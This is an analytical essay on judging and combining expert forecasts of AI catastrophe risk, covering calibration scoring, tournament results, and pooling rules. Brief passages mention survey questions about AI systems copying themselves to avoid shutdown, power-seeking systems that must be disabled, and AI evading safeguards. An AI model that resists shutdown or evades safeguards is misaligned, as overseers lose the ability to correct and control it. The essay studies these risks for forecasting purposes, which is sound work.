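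Researchers also disagree about what a good score should measure. Clemen asked whether the classical model gives experts a reason to be honest about each separate question, as some other scoring rules do. Cooke answered that honesty and quality are different things, and gave the example of two weather forecasters. Each gives a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first, it rains on exactly 5 of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days and so on. For the second, it never rains on days with a forecast below 50% and always rains on the others. A common rule that scores each day separately gives the second forecaster the better score, 0.84 against 0.67.

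Cooke thinks this shows that the rule is unsuitable, because the second forecaster's percentages are badly wrong. But most people would rather have the second forecaster, who can tell them exactly when to take an umbrella. Cooke's preference makes more sense when people need the percentages. Someone comparing AI with asteroids needs "5%" to mean 5%, and being good at telling likely events from unlikely ones doesn't make a forecaster's percentages accurate.

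The organisers of a panel on AI catastrophe could calculate performance weights without a cut-off and publish the result next to the equally weighted one. They should also repeat the calculation with different subsets of the calibration questions, as Colson and Cooke recommend, and use equal weights if performance weights do no better on the questions left out. The choice of weights hardly matters if the two results are 3% and 4%, but if they are 0.1% and 9%, readers need to know which experts' scores caused the difference and how many questions those scores are based on.

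## Finding calibration questions for an event that has never happened

The classical model scores ranges for quantities, such as the number of beef samples with Salmonella, but an AI catastrophe is a single event that either happens or doesn't. Organisers could turn it into a quantity by asking how many people AI will kill by 2100. An expert who gives catastrophe a 2% chance would put all three numbers below a tenth of humanity, because even the highest should have a 5% chance of being too low. The catastrophe would fall outside the expert's range, and the accuracy score depends on how often answers fall outside a range, not on how far. An expert could therefore get a perfect accuracy score and still be wrong about the probability of catastrophe by a factor of a hundred.

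Organisers could instead ask yes-or-no calibration questions and score the probabilities directly. A common measure is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. But different small probabilities get nearly the same Brier score. If the event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.980 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998. The logarithmic score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, separates these forecasts better, with scores of 4.6 and 6.9.

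No scoring method can make up for the lack of past AI catastrophes to check forecasts against. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved challenge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends testing forecasters on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to extend such track records to questions about the more distant future. Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises, which are good practice but can't show whether their AI estimates are accurate.

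### Where the questions could come from

Organisers have four main sources of calibration questions:

| Source | Example | Relevance to AI catastrophe | Number available | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-run AI progress | Best score on a coding benchmark next December | Moderate | Dozens a year | Low |
| AI incidents and losses | Money lost to AI-enabled fraud next year | Fairly high | A few a year | Moderate |
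| Accidents with other technologies | Fatal crashes per million flights in the 1970s | Low to moderate | Hundreds | Fairly high |
| Natural-hazard facts | Deaths in a particular eruption | Low | Hundreds | Fairly high |

Questions about AI progress are easy to score, and experts can't look up the answers. These questions mostly test whether someone can judge how fast AI is improving, and don't test whether they can judge what dangerous systems would do. The speed of improvement matters because such systems might arrive sooner or later than people expect.

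Questions about AI incidents and losses are closer to catastrophe, but somebody has to decide what counts. In a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. A similar question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework. A company's decisions about how it rates risk can therefore determine the answer to a forecasting question, or whether it has an answer at all.

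Anyone estimating the risk from AI needs some sense of how often safeguards fail, and calibration questions can test this using the long accident records of aviation and nuclear power. But pilots and reactor operators don't face a machine that might be trying to get around the safeguards, so people who answer these questions well may not be as good at estimating the risk from AI.

Questions about natural hazards are the least relevant to AI, though they test the other risks in the comparison. They are also unfair as the only test for a mixed panel, because a volcanologist will know many of the answers. Organisers could give everyone questions from all four sources and score each source separately. If the same people did well on AI losses, plane crashes and eruptions, that would be evidence of a general ability to judge uncertainty. There would be little reason to trust anyone's score as a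 guide to a catastrophe nobody has expertise in if specialists did well only in their own field.

### The questions that have resolved

The best evidence on whether short-run accuracy helps comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects including AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the organisers promised prizes for accuracy, which gave participants some reason to take the questions seriously.

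AI progressed faster than either group expected. These are the average probabilities that they gave to what actually happened on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
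| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts look much more accurate than the superforecasters on these AI questions, but they were less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which explains both results.

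Judging forecasters only on surprises favours those who predict surprises often, even if they do so indiscriminately. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) concludes that arguably the only remedy is to score all the available cases. Across all 38 questions in the tournament, the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For AI catastrophe, the no-change rule gives a probability of zero, so it would score perfectly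 in every year without a catastrophe. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result undermines two common arguments. Sceptics can't dismiss the AI specialists' 3% for extinction by saying that superforecasters have a better record, because they did no better on these questions. People worried about AI also can't dismiss the superforecasters' 0.38% just because the superforecasters underestimated AI on four questions. An organiser who had weighted participants by their accuracy on these 38 questions would have had no reason to expect the pooled estimate of long-run risk to rise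 or fall.

The study is only weak evidence that skill and views on risk are unrelated. With 169 participants, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Suppose a quarter of the variation in participants' scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would then appear as a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15 between scores and views, and the study would have only about an even chance of detecting it.

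Luck may well have mattered that much. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) argues that even 100 questions aren't enough to reliably separate good forecasters from lucky ones. If the true probability for all 100 questions is 50%, a perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total Brier score of 25. Suppose 100 poor forecasters also compete, each answering 30% or 70% at random, with an expected total of 29. Each has a 1.8% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, but the chance that at least one of them will is 83%. Superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of questions in successive years, so lasting skill does exist, but 38 questions are too few to identify it reliably.

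Epoch AI also compared participants in the 2025 survey who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. It found no significant difference in how accurately the two groups forecast five AI benchmarks (p = 0.39). Three quarters of the 421 participants gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the survey included few sceptics for comparison.

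In more recent results, specialists predicted the pace of AI progress better than superforecasters did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd also underestimated it in his own forecasts.

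This is a good reason to trust specialists more about when powerful AI will arrive, but it resolves only part of the disagreement about risk. The LEAP panel's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was only five times as high assuming rapid progress as assuming slow progress. Individual estimates of the probability of extinction differ by factors of thousands, so most of that disagreement must be about something other than the speed of AI progress.

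Larger tests are coming. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters and find out what they believe about other topics, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

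### How many questions a small probability needs

Most of the questions so far test whether people can predict ordinary developments. To compare AI risk with asteroid risk, organisers also need to know whether an expert who says 0.1% should have said 1%.

Suppose Dana gives a 0.1% chance to each of a series of unlikely events and Eli gives each a 1% chance. Whenever an event fails to happen, the evidence favours Dana by a factor of

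0.999 / 0.99 = 1.0091

If the events are independent and none of them happens, the factors multiply. The number of questions needed for evidence of 20 to 1 in Dana's favour is

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.996 / 0.00905 = 331

A panel member would need to answer about 330 questions for this, compared with ten in a typical classical-model study. Even if Dana is right, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the 331 events happens. A single event favours Eli by ten to one, and offsetting it would take about 254 more questions about events that don't happen.

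The forecasts are hard to tell apart because the events are rare, not because the forecasts are close. If Dana said 5% and Eli said 50%, their forecasts would still differ by a factor of ten, but about six questions would typically be enough if Dana were right. Telling 1 in a million from 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions in which the event didn't happen.

Waiting to see whether AI causes a catastrophe is a weak test of forecasts. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will favour someone who gave a 0.1% chance of extinction over Evan Hubinger, who gave 10%, by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11 to 1 (0.999/0.9).

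Seismologists have a similar problem with earthquakes, but they can divide a region into thousands of small cells and forecast each one. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulated forecasts for 2,000 to 20,000 cells, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, to find out how often different scores would rank one forecast above another. It recommends checking, before anyone looks at the observations, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. Organisers of an AI panel can do the same calculation before they write any questions. If they need 330 questions and have 15, they shouldn't use the scores to choose between 0.1% and 1%.

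### Worlds that can be replayed

Simulations let researchers test forecasts without waiting for real events. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran a city-building game to a certain point, saved it, and replayed it from there 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster happens in 15 of the 1,000 replays, its probability is about 1.5%. They can then compare a forecast of 5% directly with 1.5%, instead of judging it by a single outcome.

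Twenty-four AI models read written reports on the saved cities and answered questions about possible events over the next three to ten years of game time. On 940 questions about events that happened in at most 5% of replays, the true probability averaged 1.5%. The models' average forecasts were all too high, ranging from 5% to 30%. No model did better than always answering 5%, although that rule benefits from knowing that all the events were rare. The more capable models overestimated less.

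Lee and colleagues' results show that a forecaster can be skilled in other ways and still handle rare events badly. They didn't test people, so the results don't show that human experts' figures for AI catastrophe are too high. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones. Some of the error in the simulations may have been unavoidable, because each replay started from the full state of the game, while the models had only a written summary.

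A thousand replays are too few to measure a probability of 1 in a million, but a computer can run more. One replay of ten game years takes about 0.11 seconds, so a million would take about 31 hours on a single processor core. Organisers could therefore set calibration questions with tiny, known probabilities. No historical record can provide many questions of this kind.

The weakness is that an expert might learn how often floods hit a simulated city without getting any better at judging AI. Lee and colleagues found one sign that faults, at least, carry over from simulations to real events. In a strategy game, the models gave values that the outcome should have exceeded at most 25% of the time, but at the longest horizon the outcome exceeded them 56% of the time. A similar set of models made the same mistake when forecasting historical measles cases in the United States 20 weeks ahead, where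 the outcome exceeded such values 82% of the time. Whether practice in simulations improves real forecasts remains untested.

### Questions that share a surprise

The calculation for Dana and Eli assumed independent questions, which are hard to find in AI. If we treat the four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament as independent and multiply the probabilities each group gave them, the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four may reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. In that case, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

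Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its survey are correlated, perhaps because they all measure the same underlying capability. Forecasters can also make the same error on a single question. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the survey's median forecast was $16 billion a year and the answer was $30.4 billion. Participants could also give 80% ranges, and only 58% of these contained the answer, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks. Because so many people missed on the same question, the 111 revenue ranges provide much less evidence about calibration than ranges for 111 separate questions would.

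In October 2026, Calleo worked out how such dependence affects the classical model's accuracy score. He simulated experts whose ranges were exactly right and counted how many scored below 0.05, the conventional threshold for bad calibration. About 5% of these experts should score that low.

| Number of questions | Questions independent | Questions strongly dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% |
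| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% |

With dependent questions, asking more of them makes the problem worse, because the formula treats every repetition of the same surprise as new evidence against the expert. Calleo's correction replaces the number of questions, n, with an effective number:

effective n = n / design effect

The design effect is 1 when the questions are independent and grows as they become more correlated. For the 100 strongly dependent questions it is 7.86, so they are worth about 13 independent ones. If the surprises on any two questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions is worth no more than about 15 independent ones.

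Ada scored 0.10 for accuracy on ten questions, with 2, 3, 3 and 2 of the true answers falling in her four intervals. If those questions were as dependent as the ones in the right-hand column, the design effect would be 1.62 and the ten would count as about six independent questions. Her total would fall from 6.2 to 3.8, and her accuracy score would rise to 0.28.

Calleo applied the correction to three real panels, one on political violence, one on terrorism and conflict, and one on oil and economic growth. Each panel's 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to only about 11 to 13 independent ones, though other reasonable assumptions gave 8 to 15. The estimates are uncertain because every expert faces the same set of outcomes. If a whole panel underestimates AI revenue, the panel may be biased or the year may have been unusual, and one year's data can't fully separate the two.

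The correction makes the accuracy score less misleading but doesn't improve the weights. In a simulated panel with strongly dependent questions and no cut-off, corrected weights reduced the error on new questions by 14% compared with equal weights, while uncorrected weights reduced it by 17%. The uncorrected scores were too low for every expert, but they were still lowest for the worst experts. Organisers should therefore use the correction to judge how much they can learn from their questions, without expecting it to produce a better pooled estimate.

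Researchers can also choose questions that are less similar to one another. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with one another. For AI, asking an expert to forecast a benchmark score, the number of serious cyberattacks and a development in safety law would probably reveal more about the expert than asking for three benchmark scores.

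### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its distant questions, doesn't need an outcome. In Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's version, organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. A team can find out within days how close its prediction was, even if the question is about 2100.

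If Ada expects the other team to think carefully and report what it believes, her best prediction of its median is usually her own careful estimate of the truth. But if everyone expected everyone else to write 50%, writing 50% would also be the best strategy, and nobody would have to think. The rules therefore have to make collusion and lazy guessing impractical, for instance by keeping the teams apart.

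Organisers can test reciprocal scoring by asking people to forecast both an event and the other team's forecast of it, then checking whether those who do well on one do well on the other. Karger and colleagues report that the two measures have been highly correlated, at least over short periods. They still advise treating reciprocal scores as imperfect stand-ins for accuracy, and trusting them only when they demonstrably reduce noise or bias or help to predict real outcomes.

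The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it doesn't penalize errors both teams share. In 2022, someone who perfectly predicted the superforecasters' 2.3% probability of an AI winning an olympiad gold medal by July 2025 would have earned full marks, and would have been just as surprised as they were by the result. A similar error on a question about 2100 might go unnoticed for 75 years. A specialist may even lose points for using knowledge the other team lacks. Reciprocal scoring is therefore better at encouraging effort than at identifying which of two opposing groups is right.

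### Questions that would change people's minds

Another approach is to look for near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each for the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and then which earlier events would substantially change that estimate. Each interview produced a branching tree of events, and the researchers turned the results into 75 questions that could eventually be settled.

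Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how their own estimates of extinction would change in each case. From this, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is how much its answer should change a forecaster's belief on average. They expressed it as a percentage of what the forecaster would learn from finding out whether AI will cause extinction. A question about a dramatic event has a low value if the event is almost certain not to happen.

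| Question | Value of information |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of rights or property by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI system at great cost by 2050 | 1.59% |
| Best of the popular questions from forecasting platforms | 0.28% |

Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. They were also more often about whether AI systems do what people intend, and about actual harm. This is evidence that the most popular questions aren't the best for judging catastrophic risk.

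The most informative questions, such as whether AI will cause large-scale deaths, are often about rare events, so organisers face the same shortage of events. The value of information also depends on forecasters' predictions of how they would change their minds, often made very quickly. Lee and colleagues tested something similar in their strategy game by revealing a fact about the future and asking AI models to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. If people make the same mistake, the percentages in the table could be very inaccurate. The method is also laborious, and only eight forecasters rated the questions.

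Rosenberg and colleagues used the same idea with their worried participants and sceptics. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions that might bring them closer together, most of which would resolve by 2030. The groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well but barely converged. The worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk, not to the debate.

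One of the best questions was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them more. The worried group said years of progress without such a finding would reassure them. For the typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

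That 5% is an average over both possible answers, so one of them could still change a person's view considerably. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a question about 5% as informative as knowing the final outcome with someone who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance of an answer that would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of one that would raise it to 29.7%. Organisers can learn a lot about that person's reasoning from such a question, even if they can't expect it to end the disagreement.

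The 5% is also the participants' own prediction of how they would react. The questions the worried group found most informative were more about progress in making AI do what people intend, while the sceptics' were more about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Calibration questions that satisfied one group might therefore not persuade the other.

Both groups also thought it would be highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect this is mainly because a change of mind among people each group trusts would suggest that surprising new evidence had appeared. Organisers can't write a calibration question about that evidence until someone has some idea what it might be.

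## Combining experts who disagree by factors of a thousand

Suppose five experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%. They have all read the same question, discussed it and revised their answers. They have answered too few calibration questions to justify trusting one more than another, so the organisers weight them equally. The pooled probability could still be 8.2%, 1% or 0.86%, depending on how the organisers combine the answers.

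### Three pooling rules

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the five answers divided by five:

(0.01% + 0.1% + 1% + 10% + 30%) / 5 = 8.2%

The median is the middle answer, 1%. The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.1111. The organisers multiply the experts' odds, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability:

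(0.0001 × 0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.1111 × 0.4286)^(1/5) = 0.0086

0.0086 / (1 + 0.0086) = 0.86%

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the five experts has the correct model of the world and each is equally likely to be that expert. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five are trying to estimate the same thing and tend to be wrong by some factor, as often too high as too low. The median assumes only that experts err in each direction equally often, whatever the size of their errors.

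Changing one expert's answer shows how differently the rules behave:

| Change to the five answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 1% | 0.86% |
| Highest rises from 30% to 60% | 14.2% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Lowest falls from 0.01% to 1 in a billion | 8.2% | 1% | 0.086% |
| Lowest falls to zero | 8.2% | 1% | 0 |
| Lowest falls to zero and the organisers leave it out | 10.3% | 5.5% | 2.6% |

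The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimates. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to extremely low estimates, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero even if all the others are high.

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, counted seven zeros among 163 answers on extinction by AI in the 2022 tournament, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo left them out, while supposing that these people meant an astronomically low risk. But leaving out the lowest answers raises every pooled figure. Replacing a zero with a tiny number isn't much better, because somebody has to pick the number. In the example, the geometric mean of odds would be 0.34% if the organisers replaced the zero with 1 in a million and 0.02% if they used 1 in a trillion. The median has the advantage that it can include a zero without anyone deciding what it meant.

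### Expected deaths

A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the arithmetic mean of 8.2% implies at least 66 million expected deaths, while the geometric mean of odds implies about 7 million. The arithmetic mean is the natural choice for calculating expected deaths. If each of the five experts has an equal chance of being right, the expected number of deaths is the average of their expected numbers, which equals the number calculated from the mean probability.

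*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument, and adds that the geometric mean of odds can produce totals that don't add up. For example, one expert might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and of a pandemic catastrophe at 0.1%, while another reverses the two numbers. If only one of the catastrophes can happen, both experts put the total risk at 10.1%. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% for each hazard, which adds up to only about 2.1%. The arithmetic mean gives 5.05% for each, which adds up to 10.1%. Organisers could scale up the geometric means to match the experts' total, but the figure for AI would then depend on which other hazards the questionnaire included.

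One reader objected to the arithmetic mean using the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth, who is badly confused, puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a very good investment. The reply was that sometimes the tenth person has looked something up that the others haven't, and you can't tell from the numbers alone which situation you are in. Everyone can calculate the odds of a lottery and see who is confused, but in the case of AI, the worried experts think the sceptics have missed something, and the sceptics think the worried experts are confused.

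Another reader said the question was empirical, and that both the median and the average of log odds (which gives the same result as the geometric mean of odds) had far outperformed the arithmetic mean in the cases that mattered to them. That is a good reason to prefer those rules for ordinary forecasting questions, but it is less relevant to expected deaths from a rare event. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true probability is 5% will usually get an excellent score, because the event usually doesn't happen, but a government relying on that forecast would spend far too little on prevention.

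### Pushing the answer away from 50%

Some forecasters adjust a pooled probability by raising its odds to a power greater than 1, which moves it further from 50%. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that this improved the pooled forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The idea is that each person knows only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that lowers their probability to 25%. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the event, which combines to 9 to 1, so the correct pooled probability is 10%.

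The correct adjustment depends on where the experts started. If both had started at 10% and each had then seen separate evidence that raised their estimate to 25%, the correct combined estimate would be 50%. Pushing 25% away from 50% would lower the estimate when it should rise.

This makes the adjustment dangerous for rare catastrophes, where hardly anyone starts at 50%. Squaring the pooled odds of the five AI experts would reduce 0.86% to 0.0075%, which is lower than any of their individual estimates. The adjustment also assumes that the experts have different evidence. AI experts have mostly read the same arguments and disagree about how convincing they are, so they may have little separate evidence to combine.

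### How pooling can change the ranking

The choice of rule matters most when experts disagree more about one hazard than about another. Suppose the same five experts give probabilities of 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3% for a pandemic catastrophe. For asteroids, three of them say 0.001%, one says half that and one says twice that. The pooled results are as follows:

| Rule | AI | Pandemics | Asteroids |
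|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.2% | 2.0% | 0.0011% |
| Median | 1% | 2% | 0.001% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.86% | 1.9% | 0.001% |

AI is four times as dangerous as pandemics by the arithmetic mean but about half as dangerous by the other two rules. It is far more dangerous than asteroids by every rule, though the ratio falls from about 7,500 with the arithmetic mean to about 860 with the geometric mean of odds.

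In the 2022 tournament, using the arithmetic mean lowered the estimated risk from AI relative to other risks, although it can also raise it. Grilo converted participants' probabilities of extinction by 2100 into annual rates and pooled them in several ways, leaving out the zeros. Natural causes here exclude disease.

| Rule | AI, per year | Natural causes, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.120% | 0.0084% | 14 |
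| Median | 0.0129% | 0.000064% | 201 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.000047% | 117 |

A very small number of high answers raise the arithmetic mean for natural causes. The highest was 0.885% per year, equivalent to an even chance that an asteroid, supervolcano or similar event will wipe out humanity by 2100. Averaged over the 150 answers above zero, it contributes about 0.0059 percentage points, or 70% of the mean. Removing it would raise the ratio of AI to natural causes from 14 to about 48.

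Experts disagreed more about AI in absolute terms, but the median for AI was high enough that even an answer near 100% could raise the mean to only a limited multiple of it. The median for natural causes was so low that one answer of 50% was about 10,000 times as high. The arithmetic mean is therefore a poor choice for hazards with a good physical record, where an extremely high answer is more likely to be a slip or a misunderstanding than a sign of special knowledge. For those hazards, organisers should check outliers against the record before pooling the answers.

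### When averages don't settle

The same problem appears when experts estimate quantities. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 10,189 expert forecasts of 586 quantities whose true values later became known. He measured each error as a multiple of the true value, so a forecast of 30 for something that turned out to be 10 has an error of 2. As more forecasts were included, the average error never settled down, unlike the average height of a growing group of people. New errors kept turning up that were large enough to outweigh thousands of earlier ones. Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed.

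Part of the problem is dividing by true values close to zero. In one case, the panel's average forecast was too high by a factor of about 100 million. But when Cooke removed the 51 quantities with true values below 0.1, the average error kept growing.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that averaging single best guesses is unlikely to work well in such cases, whatever the weights, and that adding experts makes the result worse. He recommends asking experts for probability distributions instead and pooling those. In 49 studies, the average of the experts' median estimates missed by 1,472 times the true value on average. The median of an equally weighted mixture of their distributions missed by 3.8 times, and that of a performance-weighted mixture by 2.2 times. These figures exaggerate the usual difference, because a few very large errors account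 for most of the 1,472. The typical error from averaging medians was only about one and a half times that of the equally weighted mixture.

*Fat Tails in Human Judgment* (Lobo and Yao, 2025) found milder errors in 73 data sets containing over 169,000 estimates and forecasts. Most of the sets had more large errors than a bell curve would produce, but not so many that the average would fail to settle as more estimates were added. The paper suggests averaging the mean and the median. For the five AI experts this gives 4.6%, but the rule was meant for quantities, and nobody has shown that it works for probabilities of catastrophe.

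As more experts are asked, the average of their probabilities will settle, provided the new experts resemble the old ones, because no probability can exceed 100%. But the average may settle at a very misleading value. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 in a million and one expert in every hundred says 50%, the average will be at least 0.5%, however many experts are asked.

Cooke's advice is compatible with taking the arithmetic mean of probabilities. For an event that either happens or doesn't, an expert's probability is already a complete distribution, so averaging the probabilities also mixes the distributions. His warning applies when organisers ask each expert for one best guess at the number of people AI will kill, or at the return period of a supereruption, and then average the guesses.

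Organisers who do have distributions should mix them, as the classical model does, because averaging the experts' quantiles, such as their 5% and 95% values, hides disagreement. The variance of a mixture includes it:

variance of the mixture = average variance within experts + variance between experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each contribute about half the variance in LEAP's forecasts of AI progress. If every expert gave a bell curve of the same width, averaging quantiles would discard the disagreement and keep only half the variance. The ranges would then be about 30% too narrow, since √0.5 is about 0.71.

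A mixture can also have more than one peak. Bordley, replying to Cooke, shows that combining several fat-tailed forecasts can produce a curve with multiple peaks or a flat top, even when each forecast is bell-shaped. A central estimate with a margin of error would then mislead, because the middle of the range might be a value that few of the experts consider likely.

### The case for keeping experts apart

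Some researchers think that estimates from experts with incompatible models shouldn't be combined. David Keith, a climate researcher, argued this in a 1996 editorial, *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* His main objection was that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If four geologists think a fault is inactive and one thinks it is active, it doesn't follow that the fault has a 20% chance of being active.

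The five AI experts may disagree in this way, perhaps because the two most worried expect AI systems to pursue goals of their own, while the two least worried expect them to remain tools. The average of their answers then depends on how many people from each camp the organisers invited. If three more sceptics join and say 0.01%, the arithmetic mean falls from 8.2% to 5.1% and the median from 1% to 0.055%. If the three say 30% instead, the mean rises to 16.4% and the median to 20%. A single extreme answer usually affects the median less than the mean, but here the median is much more sensitive to the balance between the two camps.

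Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations, takes a similar view in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). He advises analysts to work out what each expert's view would mean for the decision before combining the views, because the disagreement may not affect the decision.

For example, suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people. By the five experts' figures, it would save an expected 8,000, 80,000, 800,000, 8 million or 24 million lives. If the same money could save 5,000 lives in hospitals, the measure would be the better purchase whichever expert is right. If it could save a million lives in hospitals, the measure would be better only if one of the two most worried experts is right. A single pooled figure would hide the fact that the experts' disagreement affects only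 the second choice.

But in the second situation, an official still has to choose between the measure and the hospitals. The measure saves more lives if the probability of catastrophe is above 1.25%. An official who wants to save as many lives as possible therefore treats the probability as above 1.25% by buying the measure, or as lower by refusing it, even without ever calculating an average. The measure is the better choice at the arithmetic mean of 8.2%, but not at the median or the geometric mean of odds. Since the official has to combine the experts' estimates somehow, doing it openly at least lets other people object to the method.

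Organisers should publish what Keith and Morgan recommend, but the official's problem shows why they also need to publish summary figures. They should give the individual answers and the reasons behind them first, then the arithmetic mean for anyone calculating expected deaths and the median for anyone who wants to know what a typical panel member thinks.

### People who are gloomy about everything

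Experts can also disagree because some of them give high numbers for every disaster. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks. This could be reasonable, since AI might help people make bioweapons. It is harder to explain why the people most worried about AI were also more worried about asteroids and supervolcanoes.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points out that the participants most worried about AI also gave higher probabilities of natural catastrophe. The most worried third gave a 0.14% chance that natural causes other than disease would kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. These estimates differ by a factor of 14, although the physical record is the same for both groups.

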